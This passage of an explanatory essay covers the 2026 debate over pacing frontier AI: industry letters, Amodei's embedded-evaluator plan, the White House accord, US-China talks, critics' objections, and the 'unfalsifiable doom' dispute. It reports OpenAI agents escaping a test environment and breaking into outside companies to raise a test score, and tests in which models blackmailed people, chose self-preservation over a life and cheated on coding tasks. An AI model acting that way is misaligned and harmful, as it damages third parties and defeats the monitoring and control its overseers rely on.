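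### Requests from people who build AI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment. To score better on a cybersecurity test, they had broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that people might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

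A week after that disclosure, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down in case it ever became necessary. They did not ask for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

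They wanted tools because of what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race. But each does better by racing whatever the others do, because it wins the market if they slow down and avoids losing it if they race. A promise to slow down helps only if rivals can check that it is being kept and respond if it isn't.

OpenAI later offered one way to measure the pace. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, it published figures in November showing how much its models' "perplexity" had improved, and urged other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so it falls as the model gets better. The measure is crude because developers can also make a model more capable by training it further on tasks after it has learned to predict text. Outsiders would also have to trust the company's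 figures unless someone inside could check them.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked every leading AI company to let outside evaluators work inside it permanently, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks, with the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would report incidents, examine how the company trained its models and verify that it followed its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the other companies.

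He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

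Amodei gave two reasons for writing when he did. The first was that AI was helping to build its successors, so progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought the pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

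His plan has little in common with the halt Yudkowsky calls for. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and hopes an extra year or two would give safety research time to catch up. He begins the essay by saying that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which makes "luddite" a poor description of him.

If AI would save 20 million people a year, a two-year delay would still mean 40 million more deaths, and it would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than half a percentage point. If AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the delay would have to cut that chance by more than 1.5 points. Both thresholds are much lower than those for a thirty-year halt, but Amodei does not estimate how much a delay would reduce the danger.

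Some advocates think Amodei asks for too little. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express (*The AI safety debate*) that regulation was not enough and called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on the most advanced AI. Amodei (2026) rejected that idea again in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

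### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

Trump dismissed the fear that AI could take over the world as a "hoax", according to The Indian Express. He answered the call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

On the same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises to:

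- monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government will not appoint a common auditor or prescribe how to test a model. But the signatories say it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

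In November Amodei wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his plan for evaluators. Both include an outside check, although an occasional auditor will see less than an evaluator who works in the building every day. The accord contains nothing like his limits on the pace of progress, so Trump and the companies could sign it while disagreeing about whether to slow down.

The government had also begun to cooperate with China. After Xi Jinping's state visit, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. In its own statement, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

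An agreement between two governments to warn each other about accidents is a small piece of global governance, so Kratsios's statement in New Delhi no longer describes American policy. His statement at the UN still does, because no international body runs the warning channel or can give either country orders. The accord is a domestic arrangement, so it doesn't change this.

A hotline does not limit anyone's AI, and countries can share warnings for decades without going further. A US president who distrusts international bodies is also unlikely to be preparing the way for one. Someone who fears a slippery slope can still reply that MIRI's gradual route to a ban on superintelligence also begins with promises and notifications between Washington and Beijing.

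### "A U.N. for AI"

Critics almost immediately called the 2026 proposals a push for world government. In September, Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accused Amodei, Altman and their allies of wanting "a U.N. for AI", a "supranational institution" that would give a cartel control of the technology. Its best evidence is that Altman had spent years advocating an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency before retreating from the idea. Thiel made a related case in Nashville in September and October.

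The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) is more careful, accepting that AI "poses real risks" and that Amodei opposes a blanket moratorium. It objects that a "multinational AI regime" could import foreign restrictions on what AI systems may say, since other governments do not have to respect the First Amendment. A treaty can't override the US Constitution, so it couldn't directly impose restrictions that violate the First Amendment. But companies often find it cheaper to sell one product everywhere, and might then apply the strictest country's rules to Americans too. Amodei's plan concerns how fast AI advances, so the objection would be stronger if negotiators added rules on content.

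The ladder from voluntary standards to a world state shows how far the charge is from what each party proposed or accepted.

| Proposal or agreement | What it involves | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | An international effort to develop tools for slowing AI | None yet, though the tools could support a treaty |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Outsiders with permanent access to each laboratory | Voluntary standard, then national law |
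| Amodei's coordination among democracies | Shared safety standards and limits on pace | Voluntary standards, with help from national law |
| Amodei's global coordination | Verifiable agreements with China and other states | Single-issue treaty |
| Altman's earlier proposal | A regulator modelled on the atomic energy agency | International inspectorate |
| White House accord | Company controls, auditors and board committees | Voluntary standard |
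| US–China channel and dialogue | Incident reports and talks | Below a treaty |

Nothing in the table comes near a world state. Amodei even wants the rivalry between countries to continue, which someone seeking a single authority over all of them would hardly want. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his aim to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and reports that he thinks a worldwide pause by agreement is unlikely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, to protect that lead.

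Beijing's complaint was nearly the opposite of Dossier's. The American critics fear that Amodei's plan would give China a say over American AI. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as accusing Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" and to preserve an American monopoly. The Chinese complaint is the more accurate of the two, because Amodei supports export controls.

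In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) answers critics who say that warnings about AI serve a "globalist" agenda. He argues that industry insiders and political groups are spreading this accusation because they want AI to stay unregulated. He concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. His evidence may show why the accusation has spread so quickly, but it cannot show whether the accusation is true, which is better judged from the text of the proposals.

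By November, most of the argument had moved to domestic law. Amodei's second essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) reports that California published proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories. Representative Lori Trahan also released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, which would set national minimum rules. These measures would give American governments more power, which libertarians may dislike, but they would give none to anyone abroad.

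### Do the companies want to shut out competitors?

Sacks's main suspicion is about money and would apply even to a purely American law. It resembles Andreessen's earlier story of Baptists and bootleggers, in which large companies use regulation to keep out start-ups.

By 13 September, Sacks was chairing the president's council of science advisers, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. In a post that day, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that their companies dominated the frontier and needed nobody's permission. If they refused to slow down until they got the regulation they wanted, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". The next day he told CBS News, "If you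 can't control it, then don't do it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

Sacks is right that a company can be careful on its own. OpenAI had already held back its largest planned training run of one kind after its security incidents. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same.

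But a company that slows down on its own can delay a given level of capability only by as long as its lead. If Anthropic and OpenAI are six months ahead of everyone else, a competitor will reach any given level six months after they would have, however much they slow down. Six months is also about as long as MIRI thought an American pause could last before a Chinese company caught up. Amodei wants a delay of a year or two. Sacks could answer that the companies themselves say their lead is growing, but it would have to at least double before voluntary restraint could provide even a year.

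Sacks's advice also raises a legal problem. He told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", and in the same post accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Competition authorities may well treat an agreement between two dominant companies to hold back their products as a cartel. Amodei says this is why some useful forms of coordination need government support. Sacks is right that no exemption is necessary if the law already allows such an agreement, but otherwise the companies could follow his advice only with the exemption he opposes.

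Sacks also questioned whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was independent enough to judge, saying it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". That is a reasonable question about any auditor, including those under the White House accord, because its signatories let each company choose its own.

Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* has the best short reply to the theory that the alarm is marketing. He says AI companies discourage staff from talking about the danger, and the most worried employees feel they have to resign before they can speak. Companies that wanted to spread fear would do the opposite. Robert O'Callahan, for example, who left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, gains nothing from a licence that keeps out Google's competitors.

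This defends the employees against the charge better than it defends their employers. A company might want to control how the public hears about a danger and still want to profit from the rules that follow. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and Hashim and colleagues report that it went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

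Anthropic's record on particular laws is mixed. In 2025 it backed SB 53, a California safety law whose heaviest duties fall only on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to crush start-ups would not have chosen a law that spares them those duties. But in October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, described it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. The draft makes it less likely that Anthropic wants rules so heavy that only the largest companies can survive them, but it supports the suspicion that Anthropic would like to write lenient rules for itself.

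Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares much of Sacks's distrust but objects to letting the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it now wants to slow. Sacks would leave the decision with the companies and rely on lawsuits and customers to punish mistakes. If the companies are as self-interested as Sacks says, Karpf has the stronger argument, because the public can write and enforce rules before any damage is done instead of suing afterwards.

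## What AI-safety advocates say and do about science in general

Sacks accuses the AI companies of greed, but the anti-science claim is about what AI-safety advocates believe. Their statements about AI can't settle it. What they have said and done about medicine, biology and economic growth is better evidence, and some of it predates their worry about AI.

### Longer lives and smarter people

In the 1990s Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropians, an online group who hoped to stay vigorous indefinitely and named themselves in defiance of entropy, the natural tendency towards decay. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces the outlook to Francis Bacon, who wanted science to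 rest on experiment and to aim at "effecting all things possible". The Future of Humanity Institute began in 2005 with a handful of researchers who mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement. They largely wound that work down in the 2010s, as AI took up more of their time.

Yudkowsky's plainest statement of his view is a short 2007 essay, *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*. He starts from the premise that anyone would save a six-year-old lying on a railway line and cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating illness. He finds no reason to set an age at which saving a life stops being good, so he would also restore a sickly 120-year-old to full vigour if medicine allowed it. He argues the same way about intelligence. If it is good to stop a disease from lowering a boy's IQ from 120 to 110, it is good to raise his sister's from 110 to 120. He adds that nobody should care whether the remedy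 is a stretcher, penicillin or gene therapy.

He has also attacked regulators for holding medicine back. As Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story* recounts, one of the central cases in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* is Omegaven, a fish-oil fluid for babies who must be fed through a vein. American hospitals used soybean oil instead, and many of the babies suffered liver damage. Yudkowsky cites a small trial among babies whose livers were already failing. Three of the 42 babies given fish oil died and one needed a transplant, compared with twelve deaths and six transplants among the 49 given soybean oil. In 2016 doctors still needed special permission from the FDA to use the fish oil. Scott Alexander, who had told the same story on his blog, later checked it against the account of the pharmacist who did most to get Omegaven approved. He concluded in *Details Of The Infant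 Fish Oil Story* that it was "basically true", though he had got a few details wrong.

Yudkowsky complains that the government approves new medicines too slowly, which few luddites do. He differs here from Max Tegmark, who wants to model AI law on the FDA.

Both the essay and the book predate Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt, but he does not seem to have changed his mind about technology since. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that people could probably learn to control a superintelligence in principle, but that today's researchers are not clever enough to know when they are fooling themselves. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might be, and that such people would also have ordinary human emotions and motives, which nobody knows how to give to a machine. They call modest enhancement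 of human intelligence a "net-positive technology on its own terms" and want much more investment in it.

A second page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, invites biotechnologists, investors and regulators who favour innovation to get in touch, and lists papers on embryo selection and gene editing. It also argues that if science and medicine were advancing very rapidly, there would be less reason to rush towards superhuman AI, because people could get many of the same benefits with their own brains. On this view, faster progress in other fields makes a halt to AI easier to accept.

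In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no, comparing augmented people to cyborg horses racing a Model T. They argue that enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so governments would still have to stop the AI companies first.

Other people in the movement go further. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) argues for human intelligence amplification using what Bostrom calls the reversal test. tsvibt reasons that making people less intelligent surely wouldn't lower the risk of extinction, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. The first step is too quick, because a less intelligent humanity might never have built nuclear weapons or AI. Still, an enemy of science would be unlikely to argue for making people more intelligent.

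### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Bostrom has written for over twenty years about the harm that slow progress does. *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom 2002) represents ageing as a dragon that eats tens of thousands of people every day. Priests and officials have grown used to it, and the king's moral adviser argues that being eaten gives life dignity. When engineers finally kill the dragon with a missile, the king weeps because they could have started years earlier. Bostrom calls the search for a cure for ageing "an urgent, screaming moral imperative" and calculates that finding one a year sooner would save more people than live in Canada.

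The fable also has a scene about caution, in which the chief scientist says the missile is ready a week before the planned launch. Firing it immediately would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years. The king tells her to check everything again. At 100,000 deaths a day, 146 million people would die in four years. Waiting the extra week is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a miss by half a percentage point, though waiting indefinitely would not be.

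Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applies the same reasoning to the whole future. He argues that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speeding up progress. If people settled the nearby galaxies, the galaxies could support so many lives that each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer, even if everybody remained biological. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

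Thiel could correctly quote this as support for very long halts. But Bostrom accepts delay only for the sake of a civilisation that spreads its technology through space. He describes such a future in *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024), where he asks what people would live for once machines had solved every practical problem. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, calls its imagined world post-work and post-scarcity.

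The 2003 paper makes an exception for anyone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. They can't treat a delay as almost harmless, because many of those people will die during it. Bostrom develops this exception in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Because people will otherwise die of old age, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

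In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability *x*, everybody dies at once. Launching now gives a higher life expectancy than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, if *x* is below about 97 per cent. This limit depends on how much medicine achieves, and would fall to 33 per cent if people gained only 20 extra years.

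Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer, since the choice is not only between now and never. In most of his cases, the best delay is under ten years. He favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use.

Suppose a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everybody. If everyone faces the same constant risk of death and has 40 years left on average, one person in forty dies each year. By a rough calculation, waiting a year is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of killing everybody by about two percentage points. But by Bostrom's own figure, 170,000 people die each day, which is only about one in 130 each year. At that rate, a reduction of 0.6 of a point would be enough, so a short pause would lose fewer lives than the constant-risk assumption implies.

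Bostrom is one of Thiel's chief examples of a man who wants to stop science, but his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has angered people who want to stop AI. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, treats the paper as "AI accelerationism", a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper does not endorse racing ahead, however. In the comments on its forum version, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says he would not endorse, all things considered, a view that counts only existing people.

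Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom, an opponent of theirs, observes in a note that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### What the donors pay for

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI-safety research, also funds other science. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it gave $17.5 million to Target Malaria, whose scientists want to release genetically modified mosquitoes to shrink the mosquito populations that carry the disease. It gave about $11 million to the Institute for Protein Design in Seattle, whose director, David Baker, later shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In March 2025 it announced a three-year, $120 million fund to speed up economic growth and scientific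 progress.

ITIF's 2015 nominees for its Luddite Award included a group that fought genetically modified food, but the chief funder of AI safety funds work on genetically modified insects. This funding is strong evidence of the donors' attitude to technology. It is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's, because he has no say in it.

### Pathogens and mirror bacteria

Critics have a stronger case in biology, where some of the same people want research stopped. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities, and the disputed ones make a virus more contagious or more deadly so that scientists can learn what might arise naturally. In 2011 a Dutch team passed bird flu between ferrets until it could spread through the air. Toby Ord uses the case in *The Precipice* to show how well-meant research might start a pandemic, and many people who study existential risk want governments to forbid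 or tightly restrict such work.

AI-safety advocates were not the first to ask for restrictions on dangerous gain-of-function research. Infectious-disease specialists led the early campaign, and the US government stopped funding some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order against federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. His administration dismisses worry about existential risk, so wanting to ban these experiments doesn't show that someone belongs to the AI-safety movement.

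Mirror bacteria are a purer case, because nobody has made one yet. Many of life's molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, and every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it. It might spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

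In December 2024, 38 scientists proposed in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders should refuse to pay for such work, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would not be dangerous. They did not want to restrict research on individual mirror molecules, since some may make good drugs. In 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research should be restricted.

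Open Philanthropy helped pay for this work, so a critic can connect it to the AI-safety movement. But the signatories included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, the genome pioneer Craig Venter, and Kate Adamala, who had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. People who have spent their careers engineering life don't sign such a letter because they dislike biology. Their request resembles Bostrom's rule of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

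Critics reasonably worry about the length of the list, which now includes laser enrichment of uranium, enhanced viruses, mirror bacteria, better AI algorithms and faster AI chips. There is a separate argument for each entry, but anyone who looks hard for ways knowledge could kill people will keep finding more, and nobody in the movement has said how long the list could grow before it changed science as a whole. At present the biology entries are tiny parts of their fields, but the draft treaty's restrictions on AI research and chips would cover much more.

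### The campaigners and their allies

Street campaigners hear the luddite label more often than philosophers do. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, organises protests outside AI companies. Its standard answer is that it wants to halt only the largest general-purpose systems, not ban AI, and that almost all the AI people use today would remain legal. This is a fair account of its demands, but some protesters who join because of jobs, art or the environment would be glad to see much more of the industry disappear.

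The coalition's widest disagreement about science is between transhumanists and some of its supporters on the right. Steve Bannon supported the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, and his *War Room* programme has a correspondent, Joe Allen, who wrote a book subtitled *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Yudkowsky is a transhumanist. His camp hopes that science will redesign human beings and Bannon's dreads it, but both can want the same treaty.

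Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who reject human enhancement can still join them in shutting down frontier AI, and can argue afterwards about whether to ban or subsidise enhancement. This is a sensible way to build an alliance, but it leaves them with partners who fit the label "anti-technology" far better than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

### Can anyone test the case for doom?

Critics also use "anti-science" to mean that AI-safety advocates argue in a way no evidence could refute. Andreessen made this complaint in 2023, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make it most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which drew a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The three founded Mechanize and say the company's critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

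Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training gives AI strange preferences that nobody can predict. As evidence, they cite tests in which models blackmailed people and chose to let someone die to save themselves, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and another that called itself "MechaHitler". They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues dispute the claim, replying that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are thoroughly human.

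Barnett and colleagues point out that when a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares hardly count it as evidence against their theory, because developers trained the model to sound friendly. They compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without evidence. Barnett and colleagues call the method closer to theology than to science, because if bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour never counts against it, nothing that present models do could prove it wrong.

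The complaint is partly right. An observation helps to decide between two theories only if they predict different things. A model trained to sound friendly will do so whether or not it would stay friendly with more power, so Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably discount its friendliness. But by the same rule, their list supports "alien drives" less than they claim, because a model that learned from human writing might imitate human vices whatever its deeper preferences were.

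One forum reader answered that logic is evidence too, and that some dangers can't appear until a system is capable enough to deceive the people training it. He added that when researchers deliberately produce deception in a weaker model, sceptics dismiss the result as artificial. Another reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a single superintelligent *human* with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. A defender of the essay replied that this may be a good argument, but it isn't the book's.

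The most technical exchange was about evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution selected people for having children and produced creatures who like ice cream, so developers should expect similar surprises when they train AI. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like upbringing, in which a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably come to condemn it. A reader objected that developers choose only a simple score and a fixed rule for improving it, rather than setting each connection themselves. Both the score and the rule would easily fit in a genome, the reader argued, so developers' control is much coarser than it sounds.

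Neither side can test its view on the main question of whether people will get more than one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares say that any method of control has to work the first time on an AI that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI is powerful but still correctable, as Microsoft is now, and they note that developers made each generation of models more obedient by fixing faults as they found them. That is evidence about weak systems. The belief that such fixes will keep working on an AI that could defeat its makers is, like Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a forecast about machines that don't exist.

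In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into other companies to score better on a test. This makes dangerous AI easier to believe in, but it does not show that AI has alien goals or that it will kill everyone. Specialists call such cheating reward hacking, and Barnett and colleagues had already listed it among the plausible risks. Yudkowsky did not discover it. As a forum reader pointed out, researchers reported in 1998 that a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards a target and not punished for riding away, had learned to ride in circles.

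Barnett and colleagues therefore have a good case that Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain than their evidence allows, which is a reason to doubt their treaty. But this doesn't support Thiel, because someone can be overconfident about AI without wanting science to stop.

### Too much faith in technology

Thiel calls these thinkers enemies of science, but critics on the left accuse them of worshipping technology. In 2024 Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and ideas, and together persuaded the AI industry to pursue a machine that can do everything. They trace the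 dream of a perfected humanity to twentieth-century eugenicists.

Critics who compare human enhancement with eugenics have plenty to draw on. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both Extropians, and Yudkowsky and Soares write of a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses". The comparison is a fair warning, since a project to breed cleverer people could easily turn into contempt for the rest, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that such a project might end in a grab for power. But it misdescribes what they ask for, because the eugenicists had governments sterilise people against their will and nothing in the proposals for enhancement calls for that.

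Gebru and Torres also object to building a system meant to do anything at all, because nobody can write a test for it. Engineers can test a system built for one purpose, such as reading X-rays, because they know what it should do. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to stick to defined tasks. Yudkowsky's possible exception for biology-only AI is close to the same advice. He would stop the race to superintelligence because he thinks it would succeed. Gebru would stop it too, but she thinks the goal is a fantasy and that pursuing it does harm.

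Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that superintelligence could give people almost everything they want or kill them all, depending on how developers build it. Thiel sees only the fear in this belief and takes AI-safety advocates for luddites, while Gebru sees only the hope and takes them for zealots of technology. The two critics can't both be right. A movement that wanted all science to stop would not have spent thirty years hoping to abolish old age.

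Thiel, like Gebru and Torres, worries about who will decide humanity's future. He fears that a world state will decide it, and they fear that a few companies and their philosophers are already doing so. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for longer lives and cleverer children does not answer either fear, because neither is about attitudes to science.
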